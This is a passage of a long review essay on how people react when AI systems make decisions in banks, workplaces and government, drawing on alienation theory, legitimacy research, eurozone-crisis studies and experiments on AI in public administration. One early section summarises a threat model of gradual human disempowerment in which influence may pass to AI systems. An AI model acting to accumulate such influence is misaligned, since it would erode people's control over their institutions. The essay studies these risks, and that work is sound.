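# Alienation and Resistance among People Who Have No Say over AI Systems that Run the Economy and Institutions

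## What exclusion, alienation and legitimacy mean

Banks, employers, welfare offices and courts have begun to hand decisions to AI systems, and most of the people who live with those decisions can neither question the systems nor change them. These people might revolt, withdraw, quietly bend the rules, or find that the systems serve them well enough and carry on. Social scientists have studied all of these responses among factory workers, taxpayers and the subjects of distant governments, and they rely mainly on three ideas to explain them: exclusion, alienation and legitimacy.

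A hypothetical but ordinary case helps to distinguish exclusion, alienation and legitimacy. A self-employed plumber asks her bank for a loan to replace her van. The clerk types in the figures and the screen shows a refusal. Neither the clerk nor the branch manager knows why, and the manager has no authority to overrule the result and nobody to refer it to.

### Three kinds of exclusion

To be excluded, in the sense that matters here, is to have no effective influence, and the plumber lacks influence over three separate things.

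One is the decision itself. Nobody can review her refusal and change it, so it lacks what lawyers and policy researchers call contestability. Putting a human at the counter does not guarantee contestability. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate over military drones: a human may be "in the loop" (the machine does nothing without a command), "on the loop" (the machine acts and a human can override it) or out of the loop altogether. He adds that when the factors behind an output are too complex for people to follow, even a human in or on the loop may be unable to second-guess it. In that case, a branch manager who could override the system would not know when to do so.

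The plumber also had no influence over the rules that set which facts count, how much a late payment matters and how much risk the bank will bear. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that automation often brings in outside specialists who end up making policy, although nobody gave them the standing of the institution they work for. Their example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for decisions about whom to detain before trial, which gave the firm Northpointe an influence over detention that had belonged to the state. The plumber might win an appeal on her own file and still have no influence over the rule used to score her next application.

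The bank also asked no customer before it chose to let an AI system decide. For Stone and Mittelstadt, the question of whether to let a system decide at all comes before any question of fairness, because anyone who asks only whether the system treats applicants fairly has already accepted its operator's power to judge them. They think that in many cases the system should be abolished.

A person can face one of these exclusions without the others. A bank may offer a careful appeal under rules it refuses to discuss. A parliament may debate the rules of a benefit for months while a ministry automates the office that pays it without asking anyone. It also matters whether the person can apply elsewhere. The plumber can try a second bank, though with little hope if it buys its scores from the same supplier, but a person whom the state refuses a disability benefit has nowhere else to apply.

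None of this strictly requires AI. Long before machine learning, clerks worked from lending manuals they could not change, though they often had a little discretion. A clerk who knew an applicant, for example, could describe her irregular income more favorably.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system seizes power and each AI system does roughly what its operator asks. They begin by asking why these social systems, though imperfect, serve human wants far better than chance.

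Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of influence that people have over institutions. People exert explicit influence on purpose when they vote, strike, boycott a company or buy one product over another. They have implicit influence because institutions cannot run without them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a firm needs staff and customers, so both have reasons to keep people healthy, educated and more or less willing to cooperate. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders. A clerk with a little discretion also has implicit influence. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that most of people's influence is implicit, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

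AI would weaken both people's explicit and implicit influence over institutions. Explicit influence weakens because, if machines can do the work, a strike costs the employer little, and people without wages have less to spend, so their choices as consumers have less effect on the economy. Implicit influence weakens because an institution that no longer depends on human labour and judgement loses its practical reason to look after the people who supplied them. This can happen without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human approval for every purchase and investment loses ground to one that does not, and governments fear falling behind rival governments. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which speeds the takeover. Where an institution already profits from something bad for people, it may use AI to pursue that profit more effectively.

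Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state would correct the economy, or that voters would correct the state. Their best illustration is redistribution. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, which restores people's purchasing power. The government once drew its revenue from citizens and had to keep them productive and cooperative. Now it draws revenue from AI and gives it to citizens, who depend on the payments. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a rentier state, which lives mainly on oil or other resource income and can be less responsive to its people because it does not need their taxes. On this view, redistribution repairs the economy by relying entirely on politics, just as the government loses one of its reasons to respond to citizens.

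Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but their share of influence shrinks. Output grows, crime falls and elections take place, but what people want has less and less effect on what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials. The distinction matters for resistance because hunger is hard to miss, while a comfortable population might lose its influence too gradually to notice.

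Some of this is already visible in 2026. People delegate individual decisions to software, which recommends products, trades shares, routes goods and scores people. Some users of AI companions describe them as close friends or partners, AI companies lobby against regulation that would cost them money, and states compete over the technology. AI systems can also do far more of the cognitive work that the argument requires than they could when the paper appeared. The consequences for whole societies, including states using AI to stifle protest, are still forecasts. By the paper's own figures, labour has received about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, and consumers account for around 70 percent of spending. Most governments still rely on taxing their citizens.

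The most disputable step is the one from "institutions need people less" to "institutions serve people less". Retired people supply little labour, yet many democracies pay them pensions and court their votes, which suggests that explicit influence can last without implicit influence. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still need most people to work, and that political rights have often expanded as rulers came to need educated workers and willing soldiers. Both replies are fair, but if every society so far has had implicit influence, nobody has been able to test what happens without it, and the oil states are only a rough substitute.

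### Alienation

Disempowerment concerns how much influence people actually have, while the older idea of alienation also covers whether they feel its loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation* defines alienation as a problematic separation between a self and something that properly belongs with it, such as one's work, one's government, other people or oneself. Two people can dislike each other without being alienated, but someone who comes to loathe a partner she used to trust may be. Alienation is subjective when a person feels estranged and objective when the separation stunts her life, whether or not she minds.

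Most later accounts of alienation at work descend from Karl Marx's *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*. In the bank, his account fits the clerk better than the customer. Marx held that wage labour estranges workers in four ways. First, it estranges them from what they make, which belongs to someone else and has a power over them that they do not control. The clerk hands over refusals she did not write and cannot alter. Second, it estranges them from the activity of working, which becomes only a means to a wage, so they feel at home only when they are not working. Third, it estranges them from what he called their species-being, the capacity for free and conscious activity that he thought distinctive of humans. Clerks used that capacity when they judged whom to trust with money, but they no longer use it when they type figures into a form. Fourth, it estranges people from one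 another, as when the clerk is only an operator to the plumber and the plumber is only a file to the clerk.

Marx also insisted that the alien power over the worker must be another human being, since neither gods nor nature receive the product of the work. In the bank's case, that would be whoever profits from the software. Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Marx here, because they take seriously the possibility that much of the power passes to AI systems themselves. The disagreement matters in practice because people who want to resist need somebody to direct their resistance at.

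A theory of human nature is hard to turn into survey questions. In *On The Meaning of Alienation* (1959), the American sociologist Melvin Seeman separated five things that writers had been calling alienation and restated each so that researchers could study it. The plumber could suffer any one of them without the others.

Powerlessness is the expectation that one's own behaviour cannot bring about the outcomes one wants. The plumber has it if she concludes that tidier accounts, a letter or a second visit would make no difference. Meaninglessness is a failure of understanding. She cannot tell why the bank refused her, so she cannot predict whether clearing her overdraft would help. Normlessness is the expectation that only socially disapproved means will work, and she reaches it when she decides that she has to misstate her income to get a loan. Seeman used isolation to mean distance from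 the values of one's society more than a lack of friends. The plumber is isolated in this sense if she stops caring about a good credit record, or about getting ahead at all, while her neighbours still do. Self-estrangement is doing things only for external rewards. She would be self-estranged if she began choosing jobs and moving money around for the sake of her credit score, and lost interest in the plumbing.

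The five kinds of alienation can lead to different conduct, and none of them is anger. A normless applicant cheats, while a powerless or isolated one may well stay at home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such feelings tend to lead more to withdrawal than to the cooperation that radical change requires. The entry also describes a condition that the philosopher Herbert Marcuse thought typical of rich capitalist societies in the 1960s, in which people are objectively alienated but perfectly satisfied. Social conflict then fades, because it requires people who feel some hostility to the way things are. Relative disempowerment would look much the same if it came with enough comfort.

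### Legitimacy

People obey out of fear, habit and convenience, and sometimes because they believe that whoever gives the order has a right to give it. The sociologist Max Weber thought that every system of authority rests on such a belief. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, a book chapter on algorithms in government, lists his three sources of the belief as tradition, charisma and rational appeal. A credit-scoring system has neither tradition nor charisma, so any authority it has comes from the belief that applying the same impersonal rules to everyone is a sensible way to lend money.

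Weber uses "legitimacy" in the empirical sense, to describe whether people believe an authority has the right to rule. In the normative sense, an authority is legitimate only if it actually has that right. Stone and Mittelstadt complain that writers on technology keep switching between the two senses, and they give reasons to expect a wide gap between belief and actual right for automated systems. People seldom re-examine institutions they deal with every day, calculation looks objective, and companies keep their methods secret. So a public may accept a system that has no right to rule it, and presumably may also reject one that does. Only people's beliefs about legitimacy help to predict resistance, but finding that people are content with a system does not show that they should be.

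The political scientist David Easton distinguished two kinds of support for an authority. Specific support is satisfaction with particular leaders and results, while diffuse support is a more durable attachment to the institutions and principles behind them. He saw diffuse support as a reservoir of goodwill that lets citizens put up with a bad government without giving up on democracy, but he thought it could run out. In *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), written just after Watergate, he wondered whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents.

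Recent evidence suggests that stored goodwill protects governments less than that. *The Underlying Structure of Political Support* (Menzner and Schweizer, 2026) followed a panel of Germans through 29 survey waves between October 2016 and October 2024, using eight measures that ranged from satisfaction with the chancellor to opposition to dictatorship. Diffuse support was steadier than specific support, but all eight measures lay along a single dimension, and specific support did not reliably fall first. A drop in almost any measure tended to precede drops in the others, and past satisfaction gave people little protection against new disappointment. The study covers only Germany, which has an unusual history. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a government cannot count on stored goodwill to absorb anger at an automated benefits office, and that anger may begin with discontent about something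 else.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds on which people accept an authority. Input legitimacy rests on having a say, and output legitimacy rests on good results. His *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) links the first to Abraham Lincoln's government "by the people" and the second to government "for the people". Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is effective, accountable, transparent and open to the people it concerns. She calls this governing "with the people".

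At the bank, output legitimacy would come from cheap loans, few defaults and quick answers. Throughput legitimacy would come from reasons, records and a working appeal, which would address the plumber's exclusion from the individual decision. Input legitimacy would require that citizens, through lawmakers or otherwise, help set the lending rules and decide whether software may apply them. A system could shut people out in all three ways and still do well on output, and many defences of AI decision-making rely on this.

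The European Union, which Scharpf and Schmidt had in mind, gives some idea of the risk. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) judged that input arguments for legitimacy were weak at the European level, but that broad agreement among governments generally prevented trouble. During the financial crisis that followed, average trust in the EU fell from 57 percent in September 2007 to 33 percent at the end of 2012, according to figures he cites in the later paper. These figures show how fast acceptance can fall in bad times, though they cannot show that giving people a stronger say would have sustained trust. Scharpf also connects legitimacy directly with resistance, since legitimacy helps persuade people to refrain from noncompliance, civil disobedience or violent protest.

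Danaher's "threat of algocracy" concerns whether good results can ever be enough to make governance legitimate. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. He argues that legitimate public decision-making must allow people to participate in it and comprehend it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by narrowing the room for both. On his view, even if a tax algorithm is accurate, a citizen needs to know more than that it picks out likely evaders, because the state owes her, as an equal, a chance to scrutinise the factors it uses against her.

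His example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns goods to shelves wherever there is space. Everyone understands the purpose, which is sensible, but no worker can find anything without the software. He fears that public institutions will become similarly hard to understand because of trade secrecy, machine learning that its own programmers cannot fully explain, and systems built on top of one another. He doubts that sabotage or blanket refusal would be right, even where possible, because algorithms may catch tax cheats whom understaffed agencies miss and may show less bias than officials.

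A reply, *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the obligations owed to the public. This diagnosis is probably more exact, but the distinction makes little difference to a person whom a benefits office has turned down, because without reasons she cannot find out whether the office has wronged her. Neither argument predicts how she will respond to the refusal.

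### From exclusion to resistance

The usual expectation, which is plausible but can fail at any step, is that people who are shut out of decisions come to feel powerless, then judge that they deserve better and grow resentful. Resentment leads them to withdraw or resist, and those in power respond with concessions, repression or nothing at all.

People who are excluded from decisions may not feel powerless. If the plumber had got her loan in forty seconds, she might never have wondered who decides. People who do feel powerless may not feel resentment, because resentment requires someone to blame. *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* mentions peasants who blamed fate or the weather for their troubles more readily than a remote authority. Estrangement in one part of life also does not always spread to the rest. Seeman (1967), in *On the Personal Consequences of Alienation in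 Work*, studied a random sample of working men in a Swedish community and found little sign that unrewarding work led to hostility towards other groups, political withdrawal or a general sense of powerlessness. Critics of industrial society had treated this connection as obvious, though a study of one Swedish community in the 1960s cannot settle the matter.

Resentful people who believe that nothing they do will matter have little reason to march, organise or even complain, so the sense of powerlessness that is supposed to drive resistance also discourages it. Those who do resist usually have some hope left. Even then, the people in power may not respond if they no longer need the work and taxes that protesters threaten to withhold.

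## How loss of control makes people feel powerless at work and in politics

Losing control and feeling powerless do not always go together. Researchers have looked for the link in factory workers, voters in indebted countries and, more recently, people reading descriptions of AI systems.

### Measuring control

Researchers mostly measure people's control at work by asking them about it. Many questionnaires derive from Robert Karasek's *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (1979), which argued that heavy demands harm people most when they have little freedom to decide how to meet them. Workers rate how strongly they agree that they make many decisions on their own or have a lot of say over what happens in their job. Other surveys ask whether workers can change the order, method or speed of their tasks. A contented worker and a bitter one may describe the same job differently,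 so the answers depend on the worker as well as the job.

In politics, the nearest equivalent is external political efficacy, a person's belief that institutions respond to people like them. For decades, American election researchers have asked voters whether they agree that "people like me don't have any say about what the government does", and whether officials care what such people think. They distinguish external efficacy from internal efficacy, which is confidence in one's ability to understand politics and take part. A retired civil servant may understand the budget well and still think that nobody in government will listen to her.

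Many studies of political control lack questions about efficacy and use satisfaction with democracy or trust in parliament instead. Both are only indirect measures of powerlessness. People may be dissatisfied with democracy because their party lost, ministers took bribes or they cannot pay the rent.

### From the assembly line to algorithmic management

The classic comparison of control across workplaces is *Alienation and Freedom* (1964) by the American sociologist Robert Blauner. He looked for four of Seeman's five kinds of alienation, leaving out normlessness, in four industries at different stages of mechanisation: printing, textiles, car assembly and chemicals. He relied heavily on a 1947 survey of American factory workers, and added case studies and his own interviews at a chemical plant.

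Printers were still craftsmen who largely set their own pace and methods, and a strong union protected them. Textile workers tended machines and controlled very little, though Blauner thought the close-knit mill towns of the South made this easier to bear. Car workers were the most alienated, because the line set their speed and each man repeated the same small task all day. Alienation was lower in the chemical plants, which ran largely by themselves. Operators there read gauges, walked their rounds, decided when to do routine checks and had to understand the process well enough to act when something went wrong. Alienation therefore rose and then fell as mechanisation advanced, and Blauner expected further automation to keep reducing it.

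The chemical operators controlled only part of their working lives. Blauner distinguished control over the immediate work from control over the terms of employment, company policy and ownership. He thought most American workers took their exclusion from policy and ownership for granted. A chemical operator had no more say than a car worker over which machines the company bought, but he felt freer because he could decide how to spend the next hour.

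Later researchers doubted that the machinery explained so much. The four industries also differed in pay, job security, region and union strength, any of which could affect how workers felt. *Living with Capitalism* (1977), by Theo Nichols and Huw Beynon, described a British chemical complex where many men still did heavy, monotonous lifting. Duncan Gallie's *In Search of the New Working Class* (1978) compared one oil company's refineries in Britain and France. The technology was similar, but the French workers were far more hostile to management. Gallie attributed this largely to how managers exercised authority and to the unions' outlook. His comparison suggests that two firms could install the same AI system and face very different levels of resentment.

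Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate and discipline workers, can bring the close control of the assembly line to jobs such as driving, cleaning and customer service. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025) surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. About 90 percent of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with about 40 percent of the Japanese firms, although the definition was broad enough to include fairly simple software. More than a quarter of the managers whose firms used the tools worried that they could not easily follow the reasoning behind the output. Like the plumber's branch manager, they may have to answer for decisions they cannot explain.

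The effects on workers' autonomy are mixed. *Good Gig, Bad Gig* (2019), by Alex Wood and colleagues, used interviews and a survey to study people in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa who worked online for distant clients. Most could choose when, where and how to work. But the platforms ranked them by their clients' ratings, and workers who feared a bad rating put up with long and irregular hours, lost sleep and exhaustion. Unlike the assembly worker, they had no one dictating their movements, but whether they would have work next week depended on a score they could hardly influence. These jobs would have scored as highly autonomous on a questionnaire that covered only methods and hours.

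Surveys of this kind cannot show whether the software itself makes people feel less free, because platform work differs from other work in many ways. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek tested this directly in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024). In one experiment, participants thought up ideas for a theme park while either a person or an AI system appeared to monitor them and told them to try harder. Those who believed an AI system was monitoring them felt less autonomous, complained more and came up with fewer ideas. The difference shrank when the researchers told people that the monitoring would help them improve and would not be used to judge them. This fits Gallie's view that how a technology is used matters as much as the technology itself. However, the participants were monitored only for minutes, and their livelihoods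 were not at stake.

People can also feel more in control of their work while finding it less meaningful. Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, had people do one task with an AI assistant and then a different one alone. When they went back to working alone, they felt more in control but also more bored and less interested in the work. The finding applies only to AI assistance, not to management by algorithm. It does support Seeman's decision to treat powerlessness and self-estrangement separately, and it suggests that an employer could give control back to workers without making the work feel worthwhile again.

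### The eurozone crisis as a test

Workers can see the machine or app that directs them, but voters may not notice when they lose control over economic policy. The eurozone crisis shows what can happen when that loss suddenly becomes obvious. From 2010, Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Cyprus accepted emergency loans from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In return, they signed memoranda that set out economic policy in detail, under the supervision of the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF (the Troika). In 2011, the central bank also pressed Italy and Spain to cut spending in exchange for buying their bonds. Citizens could still vote a government out, but the next government inherited the memorandum.

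Support for national democracy fell steeply in these countries, and their incomes fell too. In *Democracy in crisis*, Armingeon and Guthmann (2014) made an early attempt to separate the effect of IMF conditions from that of the economic damage. They compared European countries between 2007 and 2011 and concluded that the conditions further reduced satisfaction with democracy and trust in parliament. Critics noted that the estimated effect on satisfaction was at best weakly significant once the model accounted for austerity.

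Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso (2017), in *Democracy without Choice*, used a stronger design. They pooled Eurobarometer surveys, the EU's regular opinion polls, covering 152,196 people in 13 eurozone countries from 2002 to 2014. They estimated how likely a typical person in each country and year was to be satisfied with democracy, holding education, occupation, age and sex constant. They then compared how this likelihood changed in countries where the Troika or the central bank had intervened with how it changed elsewhere (a difference-in-differences method).

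The raw averages illustrate the method. In the six countries that eventually faced intervention, the probability of being satisfied fell from 53 percent in 2009 to 27 percent in 2012, a drop of 26 points. In the other eurozone countries it fell from 71 to 69 percent. If the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the interventions account for the 24-point difference between the drops.

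Without the interventions, satisfaction probably would not have changed equally in the two groups of countries, since the crisis hit the first group much harder. Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso adjusted for budget deficits, earlier satisfaction and each country's own trend, which reduced the estimate to 19 points for Greece in 2010, 14 points for the countries under intervention in 2011 and 10 points in 2012. They also ran the analysis as if the interventions had happened in 2009, when the recession had already begun, and found no effect once they included the country trends.

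Falling incomes are another obvious explanation. In 2012 household disposable income fell by about 5 percent on average in the countries under intervention and grew slightly in the rest. When Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso added income growth to their model, a gap of 14 to 16 points remained in each year. They also point to Germany, where the government's own labour-market reforms held down wages between 2003 and 2007 while satisfaction with democracy rose. They argue that people can accept painful policies their own government has chosen but object when outsiders impose them.

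This account also explains why people had not objected earlier. Eurozone governments had given up much of their economic freedom when they adopted the euro, yet satisfaction with democracy held up during the boom. Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso argue that citizens did not notice the constraint until a bailout revealed it. But no regular European survey asked people how free they thought their government was, so the argument about what citizens noticed rests entirely on when satisfaction fell.

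*Perceived Government Autonomy, Economic Evaluations, and Political Support During the Eurozone Crisis* (Devine, 2019) casts doubt on the idea that people become less satisfied with democracy at home because their government has lost autonomy. It uses surveys from 2009 and 2014 in which people across the EU rated how responsible their own government and the EU were for the economy. If lost autonomy caused dissatisfaction, people who held the EU more responsible should have been less satisfied. On average, holding the EU more responsible made no difference. In Italy and Portugal in 2009, people who did so were more satisfied, with odds about 1.4 times as high.

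People's views of the economy mattered much more. In 2014, each one-point drop in people's expectations for the coming year, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds that they trusted the national parliament by about a third.

Devine's measure has an important weakness, which he partly acknowledges. Someone who blames Brussels for the economy may excuse her own government and think better of it, even though she knows it has lost control. Someone else may conclude that voting changes nothing without working out who limited the government's choices. Devine treats this belief that government has stopped responding as a separate explanation, which he had no data to test. Of the rival explanations, it is the closest to low external efficacy.

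The evidence on that belief is thin but suggestive. In the European Social Survey of 2012–13, people rated how often their government responds to what the public wants, from 0 (never) to 10 (always). Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso report averages of 3.0 in Spain and 3.4 in Portugal, against 5.1 in the Netherlands and 5.7 in Denmark. But Germany, which was imposing conditions rather than accepting them, averaged only 4.0, below Ireland at 4.4. Each figure is also a single reading taken during the crisis, and Spaniards may have thought their governments unresponsive long before it.

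Better evidence that the bailouts themselves changed opinion comes from a survey that happened to be under way in Portugal in May 2011, when European finance ministers approved the country's bailout and announced its conditions. In *Economic Interventions, Economic Perceptions and Political Support During the Eurozone Crisis*, Devine and Turnbull-Dugarte compared 803 people interviewed before the news with 245 interviewed after it. The second group had less faith in the political system and was more pessimistic about the economy. Since hardly anyone's income can have changed in that fortnight, the news must have caused most of the difference, although Portugal had already requested the loan in April and many people will have expected the outcome.

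Devine and Turnbull-Dugarte then estimated, from data on all EU countries between 2005 and 2015, that about a third of the damage came through people's views of the economy. The rest may include the effect of lost control, but it also includes every cause they did not measure, as well as random error. They also mention evidence against the lost-control explanation, from a survey experiment in Spain by Alonso and Sánchez-Cuenca. In that experiment, austerity reduced satisfaction with democracy, and it made little difference whether the EU had demanded it.

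*Eurozone bailouts and national democracy* (Schraff and Schimmelfennig, 2019) compared each bailed-out country with a weighted combination of similar countries that had no bailout. Satisfaction with democracy and voter turnout fell after the bailouts, though the effects varied widely between countries. The effects disappeared within several years, even though the quality of democratic institutions kept declining by the study's measures. Schraff and Schimmelfennig conclude that economic results matter more to citizens than the quality of the democratic process.

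The loss of control was less complete than the phrase "democracy without choice" implies. Moury, Ladi and colleagues argue in *Bailed-out governments did not lose policy-making discretion during the Eurozone crisis* that governments resisted, reshaped or later reversed some of the Troika's demands. So the crisis is a test of partial exclusion under terrible economic conditions. Bailouts clearly hurt support for democracy, and by more than the recession alone would have. Nobody has shown that a feeling of lost control accounts for the difference. The safest reading is that people tolerate a loss of control more readily when times are good, so the eurozone gives governments little reason to expect that citizens will keep accepting automated decisions through a slump.

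### What people feel when AI runs the office

An experiment in Britain came closer to measuring how much control people feel they have. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, start from principal-agent theory, which studies what goes wrong when one party hands a task to another that it cannot fully supervise. They expected three problems when a government hands tasks to AI: officials and citizens may be unable to understand the decisions, they may be unable to challenge them, and the state may lose the staff and skills it would need to take the work back.

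They recruited 1,201 people from an online panel, matched to the British population by age, sex and party, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three short descriptions of how a public office works, covering tax returns, welfare claims and assessing the risk of releasing defendants on bail. The version they read was chosen at random. One version described human officials, who in the tax example were thorough but slow and sometimes made mistakes. Another described an AI system that did the routine work quickly and cheaply. Three more versions described the same benefits, and each added one of the three problems.

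After each description, participants answered questions about trust in government, about whether the country was losing control over important government decisions, and about whether "anonymous forces beyond my control" made the decisions that affected their lives. The last question is close to Seeman's definition of powerlessness.

Reading a description of an office that used AI efficiently raised people's trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also increased their sense of lost control by 0.36 points, from 4.14. The share who wanted the state to use more AI fell from 45 to 23 percent, perhaps because many felt that the office already used enough.

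When the description included one of the problems, trust fell below its level under human officials. The sense of lost control rose to about 5.4 for every problem. Among those who read that the state could no longer manage without the system, 82 percent scored above the middle of the scale, compared with 45 percent of those who read about human officials. Between 66 and 71 percent of the people who read about a problem wanted less AI in government.

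Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early gains from AI systems win public support, governments extend their use, and people notice the loss of control only when it is hard to reverse. Eurozone voters may similarly have been content with the euro's constraints until the bailouts.

The smaller effect is more convincing because people felt less in control even after reading the efficient-AI description, which contains nothing alarming. The larger effects are partly due to the wording. The tax description in which nobody can easily appeal ends by calling the office a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", and the one about dependence includes expert warnings and a recent run of errors that no one could trace. Nobody in the experiment read about a human office that was equally opaque, overworked and hard to challenge. Such an office might have made people feel just as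 powerless, in which case bad administration would be more to blame than AI.

### AI that replaces workers

Expecting AI to replace workers may also make people lose faith in their influence over politics. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. More respondents thought AI replaces human work than thought it creates work. Those who thought it replaces work were less satisfied with democracy and took less part in political discussion and activity about technology, even after controlling for their politics, social background and other attitudes to technology.

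A survey like this cannot show which came first, since people who already distrust the system may expect the worst of any new technology. Granulo and colleagues therefore ran two preregistered experiments on nationally representative samples, with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Participants read about a future in which AI either replaces human labour or creates new jobs. In both countries, those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI. A preprint of the paper reported the same result in an American experiment with 400 people.

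The fall in engagement is the more troubling result for anyone who expects job losses to produce a movement. Anger might have made these readers keener to take part, but they became less keen, as people who feel powerless would. A lack of interest, or a belief that technology is a matter for experts, could also explain the fall. Powerlessness remains a guess because, according to AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, the researchers did not examine the psychological mechanism.

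The experiments also compare a gloomy future with a hopeful one, so some of the difference may come from good news raising trust rather than bad news lowering it.

A one-off experiment like the one by Wuttke and colleagues can show that an idea changes what people say a few minutes later, because participants are randomly assigned what to read. It cannot show whether the change lasts a few days, let alone until an election, or whether people who say they are willing to engage would turn up to a meeting. Outside the experiment, people hear conflicting messages from employers, unions and politicians, and may pay little attention to any of them. Many will also learn about AI by losing a job or by getting a tax refund in two days, and either experience could influence them more than anything they have read.

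Expectations about jobs are also less uniform than the European averages suggest. In the survey behind *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5 percent of respondents expected AI to cause a range of economic harms, but 33.5 percent thought it would complement workers' skills and benefit firms and consumers. The rest doubted it would have much effect or were very unsure. The pessimists still wanted the government to tax and regulate AI.

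When the paper came out in January 2026, Granulo said in *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), a news release from LMU, his university in Munich, that AI's effect on the labour market was still limited. The fall in trust among his participants therefore came from what they expected AI to do. He suggests telling people that the future of AI is open and that democratic choices can shape it. That might restore some willingness to take part, but if those choices then changed nothing, people would have good reason to feel more powerless than before.

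### How much control people think they have over AI

Pollsters rarely ask about control. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that trust dominates the field. Trust is a poor measure of whether people feel in control, because in the British experiment trust and the sense of lost control rose together.

In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a report by the polling organisation Pew Research Center, nearly six in ten American adults said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and a similar share wanted more control. Technical knowledge does not seem to remove this wish, since more than half of the AI experts in an earlier Pew survey, also published in 2025, wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

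Pew asked about only one of the plumber's three exclusions, his exclusion from the choice of whether an AI system is involved at all. Someone who answers "none" may be describing her bank correctly. We can't tell from her answer whether she thinks she could get a refusal overturned, or whether she has ever tried.

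## Why people want a hearing, and what happens when they cannot contest a decision

If the plumber asks her bank to look at her case again, she may simply want the loan, or she may also want somebody at the bank to listen to her, whether or not she gets it. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how much each wish matters. A sufficiently accurate AI system would need no appeals if people want only correct results, but if they also want to be heard, greater accuracy will not make up for the lack of a hearing.

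### Results or respect

The argument began with studies of court procedure. For *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker staged disputes under different rules and asked participants how fair the rules were. Even those who lost thought a trial was fairer when each side presented its own case than when the judge ran the investigation. Their judgement of the procedure (procedural justice) was therefore partly separate from their judgement of the verdict.

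Thibaut and Walker's theory centres on the distinction between process control, which is how far people can present evidence before a decision, and decision control, which is whether they have any say in the decision itself (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996, *An integrative framework*). Thibaut and Walker thought people would hand decision control to a judge as long as they kept process control, because presenting evidence was how they got a good result. On this account, the plumber wants a hearing so that she can tell the bank about the large contract its software missed.

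E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a rival explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They argued that people also care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and judge it by how those in authority treat them. When officials listen to a person, apply the rules evenly and are polite, they treat her as a full member of the community. Refusing to listen implies that she does not count, which hurts even if the decision goes her way.

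The two explanations lead to different predictions about a hearing that comes too late to change the decision. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave students a task and a target for how much to get done. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change the target, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was the fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it was fairer than those who never spoke did.

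Both explanations are therefore partly right. Speaking before the decision had an advantage over speaking after it, which fits Thibaut and Walker's explanation. Speaking too late still had an advantage over not speaking at all, which fits Lind and Tyler's. But the stakes were tiny, since an unwelcome target takes a student only a little extra effort. Politeness may matter less to someone who is about to lose her home.

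A fair procedure also seems to matter most to people who lose. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reached this conclusion from a large number of studies, and it explains why governments and employers take an interest in the subject, because a fair hearing can keep the support of people whom the decision hurts. But according to *High procedural fairness*, an article on how people react to bad outcomes, a fair procedure is much less likely to protect the self-esteem of those who lose, and may even lower it. A plumber who is refused a loan after a careful hearing can no longer blame a careless bank, so she may decide that her business is not worth lending to.

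### When a hearing makes things worse

Late or useless hearings do not always soothe people. The psychologist Robert Folger found in 1977 that having a voice reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their results. But two years later, he and his colleagues found that when participants learned that others also thought their payment was unfair, those who had been able to voice an opinion were less satisfied than those who had not. Folger called this the frustration effect.

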